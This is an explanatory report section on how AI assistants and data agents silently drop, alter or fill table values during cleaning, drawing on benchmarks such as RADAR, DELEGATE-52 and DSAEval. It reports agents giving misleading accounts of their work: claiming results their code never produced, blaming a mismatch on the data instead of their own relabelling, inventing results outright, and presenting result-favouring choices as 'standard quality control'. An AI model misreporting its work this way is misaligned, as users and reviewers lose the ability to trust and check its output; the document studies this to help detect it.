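Both studies asked the models to fill in missing values, so they don't show how often an assistant adds values unasked. After early trials gave unstable output, Mangussi and colleagues forbade their models to return "NaN" or "?". Some models had tried to describe or imitate a standard method, such as filling with the mean, instead of supplying values. The rule makes sense for a benchmark, but in ordinary use a question mark is often the best answer, and an instruction to leave no blanks rules it out.

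### Retyping the whole table

A model that retypes a table can damage cells that were complete and correct. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of damage with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers text-based files from 52 fields of work, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and program code.

Testing edits is difficult because someone has to know the right result. The Microsoft researchers avoided this by using pairs of instructions that undo each other. In one example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merges them into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. A program written for each type of file compares the two versions and gives a score from 0 to 100. It ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place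 of 200 g, but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g.

Ten of these round trips in a row make 20 interactions. The documents were short, at about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, often part of a word or number), and came with some related files that the task did not need. The last column in the table gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

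| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The other 13 models were Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and nine from OpenAI: o1, o3, GPT OSS 120B, GPT 4.1, GPT 5.1, GPT 5.2 and the Nano, Mini and Chat versions of GPT 5. The average loss after 20 interactions was 50 points across all 19 models and 25 points for the top three. The paper describes the top three as corrupting 25% of document content, which is fair shorthand. But the score gives different parts of a document different weights, so a 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the cells in a table would be wrong.

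The first column of scores represents a user who asks once for a clean table better than the second does. Even in that column, the best model lost 3 points after a single round trip. Most round trips were nearly perfect, and a few severe failures caused about 80% of the total damage, so someone who checks the first two or three results and finds no errors has learned little about the next one.

Results depended heavily on the type of file. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only field in which most models passed, with 17 of 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, passed in 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better on repetitive, tightly structured files, such as database schemas and descriptions of molecules, and worse on prose and on less common formats, such as earnings statements and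 music notation. A wage table's repetitive layout should help, but a model can't work out a lost wage from the rows around it, whereas it may be able to reconstruct a line of code it has garbled.

Document length also affects the score. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens. A table with 1,000 rows is several thousand tokens long even if each row has only a region and a wage.

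Weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, so the damage gets harder to spot as models improve. Suppose a model retyping the wage file stops 100 rows early, and those rows all belong to the employer that pays 26 euros. The South mean falls to (300 × 16 + 100 × 26) / 400 = 18.5, but counting the rows reveals the loss. If the model instead returns all 1,000 rows but changes 26 to 62 in ten of them, the South mean rises to 20.72 and the row count is still correct.

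Asking another model whether two versions match is also unreliable. Among documents of roughly the right length, GPT 5.4's ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the researchers' own scores. Model judges tended to rate a damaged document too highly because it still looked like the original.

In the benchmark, four GPT models that could read and write files and run code scored on average 6 points lower after 20 interactions than they did without these tools. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without them. A program can change one column and leave every other cell alone, but the models often rewrote the files directly instead of running code. GPT 4.1 used code for 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%.

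This result is weaker evidence about data cleaning than it seems. The set-up was basic, and the researchers deliberately left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Converting "€26,00" to 26.00 is also such a task. A code agent that does it with a script doesn't retype the table, so its mistakes are more likely to be the coercions and dropped rows described in earlier sections.

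The scores also cover no model newer than March 2026, and current models probably do better. GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, which are 16 months apart, scored 14.7 and 71.5, respectively.

### Estimate or invention

If a model writes 16.40 into a blank cell, whether the number is an estimate or an invention depends on what the user receives with it.

An estimate has a method that someone else can question. One line is enough to describe a formula, but if a model wrote the value, the user needs to know which model it was, what information it had and what it was told to do. Running the model again may give a slightly different number, but these details still let the user see, for example, that it worked from the region alone or that nobody tested it on known wages. If the user hides some of the recorded South wages and the model fills them in well, the test shows only that the model can reproduce wages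 around 16, while the missing ones average 26.

When the model fills in a fact from memory, such as the year a company was founded, the user needs a source to check. A margin of error is of little use, because there is a right answer and someone has published it.

The filled cell also needs a mark, such as a second column that labels each wage "recorded" or "model". The user can then remove the fills, or compute the South mean with them (16.4 in the earlier example) and without them (16). Without the mark, the next person to open the file sees 500 wages and has good reason to think all of them were recorded.

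Finally, the result has to reflect the uncertainty about the filled values. The spread of a model's answers isn't enough for this, since Holtdirk and colleagues pooled five draws for every gap and their intervals still missed the true value far too often. They suggest that language models may be more useful for proposing how the missing values could differ from the recorded ones, while the analyst computes the result under each proposal. A model might identify that the 200 blank wages all came from one payroll format, perhaps from one employer that pays more than the rest. The analyst would then have a reason to try the higher fills described earlier, and could show the user the South mean under each assumption.

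## How AI assistants handle flawed tables in tests

An assistant that recognises "€26,00" as a wage gets both regional means right, but one that replaces it with a blank overstates the gap between them by 40%. Researchers test how often language models make the right repair by planting errors in a clean table, asking the model a question about it and comparing its answer with the one a correct repair would give.

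### The RADAR benchmark

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, built a large test of this kind at Google. (Yan and colleagues later chose the same name for their Fail Loudly runtime, which is unrelated.) Twelve data scientists supplied 53 tasks, each with one right answer, about 27 public tables that cover subjects such as taxi trips, Olympic medals and nurses' pay. A team of experts then wrote 260 small programs, each of which plants one of five kinds of flaw in a table:

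- missing data, meaning empty cells
- bad values, such as −1, 9999 or "#REF!"
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another
- inconsistent logic, such as a trip that ends before it starts.

Each program changes at least one cell and at most 10% of the rows, and puts the flaws where they affect the question. Combining the tasks with different flaws, table lengths and numbers of columns gives 2,980 test items. The main results come from 313 of these items, whose tables have 10 columns and about 8,000 tokens.

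The right answer is *A* = *f*(*Q*, *T*ᵣ), where *Q* is the question, *T*ᵣ is the damaged table after a correct repair, and *f* is the program that computes the answer. A correct repair replaces a flawed value if other cells determine it, as height and weight determine a missing body mass index. Otherwise, it deletes the row.

The paper illustrates the flaws with three taxi rides and the question "What is the average fare per mile?"

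| Ride | Miles | Fare ($) | Fare per mile ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R001 | 5.3 | 18.50 | 3.49 |
| R002 | 8.2 | 25.00 | 3.05 |
| R003 | 7.0 | 28.75 | 4.11 |

The average in the clean table is $3.55. In the version with bad values, the fare for R003 is −1, and a script that uses it unchanged gets (3.49 + 3.05 − 0.14) / 3 = 2.13. Nothing else in the table gives the true fare, so the correct repair is to delete the ride, which makes the answer (3.49 + 3.05) / 2 = 3.27. An agent that fills in the mean of the other two fares gets 3.22, which is marked wrong because the benchmark accepts a decimal answer only if it is within one unit in the last place.

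The same version gives R002 an impossible drop-off time, "99:99". The question doesn't use that column, so R002 can stay. An agent that deletes every row with a suspicious cell is left with one ride and an answer of 3.49.

In the version with missing data, R002 has no distance. Leaving that ride out, as pandas does by default when averaging, gives (3.49 + 4.11) / 2 = 3.80. This is correct under the benchmark's rule, even though the undamaged table gives 3.55. A benchmark score therefore measures how often a model makes the repair the experts chose. It doesn't penalize bias from dropping rows that nobody could have repaired. If the 200 South wages had really been blank, 16 would have been the correct South mean under the same rule.

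### Scores in mid-2025

Gu and colleagues tested nine models, first with text alone and then as code agents that could take up to five steps. In both cases, they listed all five kinds of flaw with examples, and instructed the model to recover flawed values where it reasonably could and discard rows that were beyond recovery or suspect. People who upload a file and ask for an average rarely give such detailed instructions.

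The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the code agents got right.

| Code agent | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
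| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 20.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 |

o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables, so its errors on the damaged ones came from the flaws and not from the arithmetic. The paper's introduction puts its drop at 59%, which is the figure for inconsistent logic, the worst of the five. Averaged over all five, it got about 62% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 11 points to missing data but started from a lower score. Each figure rests on about 50 tasks, so one task is worth about two points and small differences between models mean little. All of these models are now more than a year old.

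Models that worked only in text also had trouble with the arithmetic. When asked for the average charge per mile in an undamaged table of 171 taxi trips, GPT-4.1 calculated the figure for ten trips, got an average of 6.80, and then submitted 7.13 after a vague adjustment for the rest. Text-only scores fell to nearly zero on the longest tables, while code agents' scores hardly changed with table size.

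### Dropping a row or working out a value

The flaws other than formatting fall into two groups of just over 100 test items each. In one group, the model has to use other cells to derive or replace a value, and in the other it has to drop the row.

| Model | Derive, text only | Derive, with code | Drop, text only | Drop, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.5 | 56.2 | 47.1 | 62.4 |
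| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 66.7 |
| o3-mini | 31.4 | 35.6 | 25.8 | 37.3 |
| o4-mini | 47.6 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 67.6 |

When o4-mini could run code, its score rose by 19 points on items that require dropping a row and fell by 3 on items that require deriving a value. Gu and colleagues observe that code lets agents apply generic routines, such as dropping rows with missing data, without necessarily identifying what is wrong. That fits the pattern in the table, since one standard command deletes incomplete rows, but an agent has to work out for itself that a body mass index can be calculated from two other columns.

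The paper prints several complete runs that show a generic routine in practice. In a table of Olympic medallists, some ages had become −1. GPT-4.1 found three gold medals with this flaw and replaced each age with the athlete's average age at their other gold medals. But another row in the table gave the athlete's age at the same Games. If a swimmer won two golds at 23 and one at 27, and the age for one of the first two was −1, this method would fill in 25 instead of 23.

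Gemini 2.5 Pro made an error on a clean table when asked to average the speed of a moving object. Before averaging, it used a standard outlier rule to remove the most extreme speeds, although all the movements were plausible.

Unsafe code can also produce a right answer. DeepSeek-V3 correctly computed the average return on investment for a table of films in which some amounts had extra text. It cleaned the budgets by deleting every character that wasn't a digit or a decimal point. The column it used happened not to need this repair. The neighbouring column, which holds budgets in 2013 dollars, had the entry "$10,823,267 2013 adjusted dollars", and the same line of code would have turned that budget of about $11 million into $108 billion.

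### Newer models and marked errors

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent models still struggle with these tables. It examines whether models fail because they miss the errors or because they mishandle them. Reviewers went through 154 of the benchmark's damaged tables, identified every wrong cell that could affect the answer, and decided for each affected row whether to correct or drop it.

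Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini then answered the same questions about the damaged table, the damaged table with the wrong cells marked, and the repaired table. For the marked version, the models were told that the marks were verified and that they should correct a marked value if the table supported a reliable replacement, and otherwise exclude the row.

Marking the errors made little difference, and the small changes were statistically uncertain. With code, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones. Since no score can exceed 100%, all three models got at most 61% of the marked tables right, and at least one got at most 41%. The marks added text to the affected cells, which may explain part of the gap, but most of the difficulty still seems to be in repairing the errors. For example, an assistant with a list of the 200 wages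 in the unusual format could still drop them all.

The models are also unreliable at finding errors, and their success depends partly on row order, although the order has no bearing on the question. On 60 of the tables, Zhang and colleagues moved the affected rows without changing their contents. Working in text, GPT-5 Mini listed every affected row 43.9% of the time when those rows were near the top and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. The same move improved the other two models' rates by about 12 points. Spreading the affected rows out lowered the rate by 8 to 16 points compared with keeping them close together. Code agents also did better when the affected rows came late, though by less. Row order had a similar effect in the earlier example, where pandas read dates differently depending on the first row.

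The researchers also had models inspect five shuffled copies of each table and then follow detailed guidance on repairs. Across all 313 items, this gave five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, accuracy 3.8 to 18.5 points higher than an ordinary code agent. The study included no model from Anthropic or Google and only a small one from OpenAI, so it can't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

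### Placeholders and vague requests

The five general-purpose models in the property-sales test by Spreafico and colleagues found ordinary blanks but often missed placeholders such as −1. Telling a model about placeholders doesn't fully solve this problem. The instructions for the RADAR benchmark gave −1 and 9999 as examples of bad values, but the best code agents still got only 54.7% of the tasks involving bad values right.

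Spreafico and colleagues also varied how specific the request was. They pasted a table into a short prompt and asked whether the model could perform a named task on it. When the task was "outlier detection", all five models dealt with every column on the researchers' checklist, though not accurately. When it was "data cleaning", two of the five did nothing about outliers, and the best model covered 27% of the checklist. The tables also differed, since the one for cleaning mixed several kinds of error. A user who asks for a clean file could easily assume that cleaning includes a check for outliers.

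Given the same broad request, the models mostly standardised formats, sometimes filled gaps and almost never removed duplicates. Even when asked specifically for "data standardization", GPT-4o often rescaled the numbers instead of putting entries into one format. On the wage file, that could turn hourly wages in euros into numbers without a unit.

These models are old, and the researchers tested them only on altered versions of a single 100-row sample, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to how current assistants behave.

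### A more favourable result from hospital data

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Data Cleaning and Feature Engineering* (Babli, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote cleaning scripts for two databases of intensive-care records and a US health survey. The scripts had to fill gaps, detect outliers, correct types, remove duplicates and convert units.

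The researchers scored the scripts against two experts' judgements of 2,000 records from each dataset. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the real problems and raises few false alarms. On the main intensive-care database, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.90, GPT-4 0.89 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.85. A conventional pipeline of fixed rules averaged 0.77.

The study also used the cleaned data to predict which patients would die in hospital. When a random patient who died was paired with a random patient who survived, the prediction based on Claude's cleaning gave the patient who died the higher risk in 85.1% of pairs, compared with 80.3% after cleaning by rules and 76.1% without cleaning.

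These models date from the first half of 2024 and are older than those in the RADAR benchmark, yet they did well. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Each model received the complete data dictionary, which defines every column, along with 50 sample rows, worked examples and a precise description of the task. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the researchers supplied the criteria *C* as well as the dataset *D*. The fixed rules were also easy to beat in places. For instance, they removed only exact duplicates, while the task included near-duplicates.

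Neither measure covers all the harms in earlier sections. The experts could judge whether a filled-in laboratory value was reasonable, but not whether it was true, because nobody had recorded the real value. A filled-in value that helps to predict deaths may still distort a comparison of two groups of patients. Babli and colleagues recommend expert oversight to prevent "silent data corruption".

### Wrong answers that look normal

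Yan and colleagues studied how an AI agent's failures appear to the user. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plan against its results, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three data analysis benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these (69.8%, or 38% of all tasks), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. In another 84 it delivered nothing, so the user could see that it had failed.

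The audit assigns each of the 405 errors to one of five categories. The most common was wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong files or rows, which affected 17.6% of the tasks with a delivered result. Wrong transformations affected 12.4%. In one of these tasks, the agent had to put two top-five lists side by side. It didn't match them by rank, so it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. The remaining three categories (wrong calculations, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data) add up to about 12%.

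Only some of these errors concern data cleaning. Selection errors could include a filter that loses rows but also choosing the wrong file, and transformation errors could include a bad type conversion but also a bad join of two correct tables. The paper has no separate category for cleaning, so cleaning caused at most 405 of these failures.

In the audit, Yan and colleagues use "silent" in a different sense, for errors where the agent delivers a wrong result without indicating that it failed. An agent that wrote "I excluded 200 rows" above a wrong answer could still have made a silent error. The audit covers only runs that scored zero, so it would not count an agent that dropped rows without saying so but got the right answer.

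### Reporting is a separate skill

None of the tests above measures how often an assistant tells the user what it excluded or filled in. In the RADAR benchmark, an agent submits its result with a command that accepts only the bare answer, so explaining what it did can't affect its score. An agent that drops the right rows without mentioning them gets full marks, while one that drops the wrong rows gets none, even if it explains exactly what it did. DELEGATE-52 and the imputation studies likewise scored files and estimates, not the explanations that came with them.

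Gemini 2.5 Pro's run on the table of movements shows what such scoring misses. Its script contained lines to count and print the rows it dropped for blanks or repeated timestamps, but the model had written them as comments, which Python ignores. A note beside the first line described the original row count as "optional, not part of final answer". The model submitted "3.694" as its answer, and its working notes included the outlier rule but not how many values the rule removed.

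Spreafico and colleagues graded the wording of replies as well as their accuracy, checking, for example, whether a reply gave clear steps and dealt with each column separately. They also scored how ready each reply was to use. Finished data scored highest and a description in words scored zero, so an assistant could not gain marks on this measure by listing its changes.

*DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, comes closer to grading the report itself. In one case study, an agent left out two required sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which biased the sample. In another, an agent calculated everything correctly but omitted the limitations and safety disclaimer its report had to include. These are examples of missing disclosure, and they don't show how common it is.

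Tables like those in the RADAR benchmark could be used to test disclosure, because the damaged cells and their repairs are already known. The test would also need the agent's cleaned table and its full reply to the user. Graders could then list the changes that affected the answer and count how many the reply mentions, with the number of rows affected and the rule used. On the wage file, "The gap is 14 euros" and "The gap is 14 euros, leaving out 200 South wages that I could not read" would get the same accuracy score, since both give the same wrong figure. But a user who gets the second reply knows which wages to check.

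## Why the changes go unreported and are hard to spot

Mentioning the 200 unreadable wages would add only one clause to a reply. A code agent usually has the facts for that clause at some point in its session. Following one request from start to finish shows where they get lost.

### From request to summary

Suppose a user uploads the wage file and writes "Clean this and give me the average wage in each region." The instruction seems to permit any treatment of any entry, and the user doesn't yet know that the file mixes two number formats. The agent could ask how to handle them, but *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data agents, lists missing clarification as one of four open reliability problems.

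The agent loads the file and tries to convert the wages, but `to_numeric` stops with an error message that contains the entry "€26,00". This is the best moment to find the problem. Instead, the agent adds `errors="coerce"`, the shortcut described earlier, without counting similar entries.

An average then skips the 200 blanks. Scikit-learn's standard linear regression would raise a second error on them, and the shortest fix would again be a single command, `dropna()` or `fillna()`, the kind of generic routine that Gu and colleagues observed.

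After the repairs, the code runs without the errors that were the only sign of trouble. The code outputs two numbers, 30 and 16, and the agent puts them in its reply because the user asked for two averages.

| Stage | What the session contains about the 200 wages | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| the file loads | all 200 entries, as text | nothing |
| the conversion stops | an error message with one of the entries | nothing |
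| the agent adds `errors="coerce"` | one setting in one line of code | the setting, if they open the code |
| the script runs | a South mean from 300 wages, without a count | nothing new |
| the agent replies | everything above, further up | "South: 16 euros" |

The error message is still in the session, and a user could scroll back to it if the product displays the agent's code and errors, but someone who receives the answer in an email can't see it.

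### A relabelling that passed review

A similar run appears in *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of 641 data science problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to clean the text of 732 social media posts, score their sentiment with a program called VADER, and chart the results. It also compared VADER's ratings with the sentiment labels already in the dataset.

The agent had sorted VADER's ratings into positive, negative and neutral, but the dataset had 279 different labels, so the agent wrote a function to sort those into the same three groups. The function looked for words such as "joy" or "anger" in each label and called the label neutral if it found none. "Miscalculation" and "Renewed Effort" became neutral. In total, 422 posts (58%) ended up in the neutral group.

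The function labeled 422 posts neutral, but VADER rated only 82 neutral, so the two had to disagree on at least 340 posts. The agent's final report gives an agreement of 42.62%, or 312 posts, which leaves 420 disagreements. The function's neutral labels therefore accounted for at least 81% of the disagreements. But the agent blamed the disagreement on nuances in the original labels that VADER had merged into broader categories. In its report, it called the labels "standardized" and didn't mention the word list or the neutral default.

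An AI judge gave this run 8 out of 10 for reasoning, 8 for code and 7 for the final result, and praised the match between the report and the code. A reader would need to know about the neutral default to understand why the agreement figure is so low, even though the figure may well match the code exactly.

### Reports that don't match the code

In other runs, according to *DSAEval*, some agents reported specific accuracy scores or model settings that their code had never successfully produced. The paper gives no rate for this, and one of its printed assessments suggests that such cases would be hard to count. The judge in that assessment criticises a forecasting report for error figures that the code did not produce, then states that the code calculated them.

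An explanation can also describe a step that the code omits. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give the hypothetical example of an agent that claims to have excluded trial accounts while its database query includes them. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions that each required an SQL query. In one version, the model wrote a short summary of its intended operations before writing the query.

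When the model wrote a summary, 83 of the 100 queries ran, but the answer was consistent with both the query and the summary in only 67 cases. Without the summary, 84 queries ran and all 84 answers passed the consistency check, which had no summary to compare them with. Because the model wrote the summary before the query, a mismatch may mean only that the model changed its plan. But a user who receives that summary as an explanation will believe the agent did something it didn't do.

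Dutta and Moharir also checked the queries behind the correct answers. In three versions of the test, 11 of 20, 13 of 22 and 11 of 24 correct answers came from queries that failed the check, for example because a filter was missing. The samples are small, and the true rate could be much lower because the checker sometimes rejected valid queries that it couldn't match to the reference.

In the wage file, coercion is a faulty method that gives the right North mean only until a North employer adopts the "€26,00" style.

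Most reports are true but incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared code with reports for 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams. All of them examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. A language model given only the written report could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and about 53% of those in the human teams' code.

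When the model could read the code and the report side by side, it judged that only 7–9% of decisions had no matching statement. Vague wording is one likely reason for the difference. "We removed invalid records" matches a line of code that deletes rows, but a reader couldn't tell from it which rows were deleted. The 7–9% figure is uncertain, because in one comparison a different model found roughly twice as many unreported decisions.

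These agents also had more reason to disclose what they did than most assistants do, because Bertran and colleagues instructed them to document all their methodological choices. The standard version of the instructions named exclusions and the handling of missing data. A user who asks a chat assistant for an average gives no such instruction.

### What the studies explain and what is conjecture

None of these studies establishes why an agent leaves a repair out of its reply. The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what the agent had to do before starting work.

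In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman built tests from ten groups of datasets with known hazards, such as units that need converting or sources that cover only part of the period. They scored the data and the warnings separately, and an agent passed only if it got the data right and warned the user about the relevant hazards. The vaguest request was "clean and prepare this data for analysis". On five tasks with this request, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 one, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite none. Each model had only one attempt per task, so these results are a rough guide.

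The researchers then made Haiku work in four stages (plan, run, verify and resolve), and asked it about possible hazards during planning. The share of hazards it mentioned rose from about 0.74 to 0.90. Its overall score also improved, mostly because of the planning stage and because fewer answers were lost to formatting errors. Asking it to criticise and redo its work accounted for only about 6% of the improvement.

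Haiku could therefore report many of the hazards it had been leaving out, without any retraining. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure happens largely because nobody asks about hazards. However, their test measures warnings about the data, not accounts of what the agent changed. They also detected warnings by searching replies for key phrases. A reply could score well by warning that the wage file mixes number formats, without mentioning that the script had dropped 200 workers.

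Training may explain why models leave changes unreported, but none of the studies here varied how a model was trained. If developers reward models for correct final answers, or for replies that people rate highly, a short, confident reply could score as well as one that lists 200 exclusions, or better. This explanation is plausible, and the benchmarks in the previous section mostly score answers in the same way.

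The models may also be imitating the human writing they learned from. In the soccer comparison, the human teams' reports left out more than the AI agents' did. Or the models may just be answering the question, since the user asked for an average and not for an account of the cleaning. Haiku's improvement fits all three explanations, and none of them requires an intention to hide anything.

Chen and Arifuzzaman note that Anthropic presented its Claude Opus 4.8 model as better at flagging uncertain items for people to review. This is the developer's own claim, but if it is true, how well models flag such items can change from one model to the next.

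### What a spot check finds

Readers who doubt a cleaned table often check a few records, which usually exposes a wholly invented dataset but can easily miss errors in a small share of rows. Suppose a payroll clerk checks three colleagues' wages from memory, and an invented wage has a one in ten chance of matching the real one. All three would match one time in a thousand (0.1³) if the whole table were invented, but 94% of the time (0.98³) if the table were real and 2% of its rows were wrong.

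More generally, if a share *p* of the rows is wrong, the chance that *n* random rows include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 2% of rows were altered, checking 20 rows at random gives a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of finding at least one altered row. A 95% chance takes 149 rows. For small shares, dividing 3 by the share gives a close estimate, in this case 150. The formula assumes a very large table. In a file of 1,000 rows with 20 altered, 138 rows are enough for a 95% chance, because no row is checked twice.

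An error in 2% of the rows can distort a result. Suppose a model retypes the wage table and turns 26 into 62 for 20 South workers. The South mean rises by 20 × 36 / 500 = 1.44 euros, and the gap between the regions falls from 10 to 8.56. Someone who checks 20 random rows will miss all the altered wages about two times in three.

The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every altered row they look at. That is safe if they compare each row with the source, but not if they only read the cleaned table, because an hourly wage of 62 euros might be real. If they recognise only half of the altered rows they look at, a check of 20 rows has an 18% chance of catching at least one, and they would need to check 299 rows for a 95% chance.

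The coerced wages should be easier to find because they make up 20% of the file. A random sample of 20 rows would include at least one of them 98.8% of the time. But people who want a quick look usually open the top of a file, and the pandas command `head()` shows five rows by default. The first 500 rows of the wage file are all North workers, so even someone who read the first 20 carefully would find nothing wrong.

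If the script has dropped the 200 rows, no sample of the cleaned file can reveal the loss. Someone could compare all 800 remaining rows with the source and find that every one is correct. A check for missing rows has to start from the raw file. If a reviewer picks 20 of the original 1,000 workers at random and looks for them in the cleaned file, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will be missing.

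Checking totals may not help either, since dropping the 200 workers barely moves the overall mean.

### Why reviewing the method isn't enough

A reviewer who read only the script for the wage file, and not the output, would have no strong reason to object. The script coerces the column and averages the recorded wages by region, and analysts routinely do both. The error becomes visible only when someone asks which entries turned into blanks.

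Researchers can measure how far defensible choices move a result by giving many analysts the same data. The soccer question comes from a 2018 study of this kind, in which Silberzahn and colleagues recruited 29 human teams. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The odds ratios ranged from 0.89, which would mean slightly fewer red cards for players with dark skin, to 2.93, which would mean far more.

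Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents, using the soccer data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and US election surveys. The hypothesis for the surveys was that people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their declared ideology. The researchers specified what the agents had to estimate and left the rest of the analysis to them.

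Four language models each worked under five sets of instructions, ranging from scepticism about the hypothesis to a demand to support it. A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run, including the code and its output, and passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). Balaji and colleagues cite the version published in a journal in July 2026 and give a pass rate of 86%, so the exact share is unclear.

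Runs that passed the audit still disagreed, and on the election data their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most demanding instructions than under the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 points on the programming trial. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs under the two most demanding sets of instructions, compared with about 22% under the others. These rejections narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

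Few users would write instructions as extreme as those two sets, and describing the hypothesis as likely or unlikely made only a modest difference. But the demanding instructions matter for data cleaning because they told agents to present their data processing as "standard quality control" while choosing procedures that could strengthen the result. Trimming implausible values is standard quality control, so a reader can't tell from that phrase whether an agent trimmed them for a good reason.

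In a more reassuring test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices the team had left undocumented hardly affected the answer, at least for that method.

### Decisions that a checklist leaves out

A reviewer with a checklist can catch undocumented choices, but only the kinds that the checklist's author thought of. Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions in the 207 soccer analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 into 21 fixed categories. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of these categories.

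Balaji and colleagues built their list by having language models extract each decision from the scripts' code and group decisions about the same question, such as what to do with players whose skin tone nobody had rated. This produced 317 decision points with 777 options in total. The number of decision points is approximate, since repeating the last grouping step on the same input gave between 281 and 317. The common decision points were much more stable than the rare ones.

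The earlier study's curated checklist had no counterpart for 60% of the decision points that the analyses used most. Some of the missing points are directly relevant to silent changes. For example, some scripts switched off all warnings, which in pandas would also hide the message about malformed lines that `on_bad_lines="warn"` is meant to produce.

The researchers also examined which decisions were associated with the final verdict on the hypothesis. Among 36 decision points, the method for calculating standard errors had the strongest association. The treatment of missing skin-tone ratings came third, just behind the choice of regression model. These choices weren't randomly assigned, and agents who dropped the missing ratings may have differed in other ways, so the ranking doesn't prove that the treatment of missing ratings changed any verdict.

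Even a long list of analysts' decisions may explain little of why their results differ. In a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 human teams tested the same hypothesis about immigration. According to Balaji and colleagues, 95.2% of the variation in the teams' results remained unexplained after the researchers accounted for the decisions they had identified. Some of that variation may come from small steps that nobody thought worth recording.

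### Are silent changes harder to spot than invention?

How hard a change is to spot depends on what the reader has. The table compares an invented dataset with two partial changes to the wage file, using the same assumptions as the spot checks above.

| Check | Invented dataset | 200 South rows dropped | 20 wages altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up one randomly chosen worker from the raw file | 90% | 20% | 2% |
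| compare 20 random rows of the cleaned file with the source | almost 100% | 0% | about a third |
| compare every row of both files | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is the chance that the check exposes the problem. The partial changes are clearly harder to find for someone who reads the output and perhaps looks up a worker or two, such as a manager who gets the summary or a colleague who receives only the cleaned file next month.

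Invention can also be hard to spot. If nobody knows any of the records, as with a new survey of strangers, nobody can check them from memory. A model can also produce results without analysing the data at all. In early runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, and others repeated the published soccer findings from memory. Those repeated findings would have matched the published study, so a reader would have needed a record of the session to see that no calculation had produced them.

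Silent changes are not harder to spot for someone who still has the raw file and compares it with the cleaned one. The person who uploaded the file can usually do this. For them, a partial change can even be easier to trace than an invention, because most rows match and the differences show which cells changed.

Counting the changed cells doesn't show whether the cleaning was correct. In the wage file, correct cleaning changes 200 cells from "€26,00" to 26.00, and coercion turns the same 200 cells blank, so the user has to look at what the cells now contain.

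## Ways to prevent, record and detect the changes

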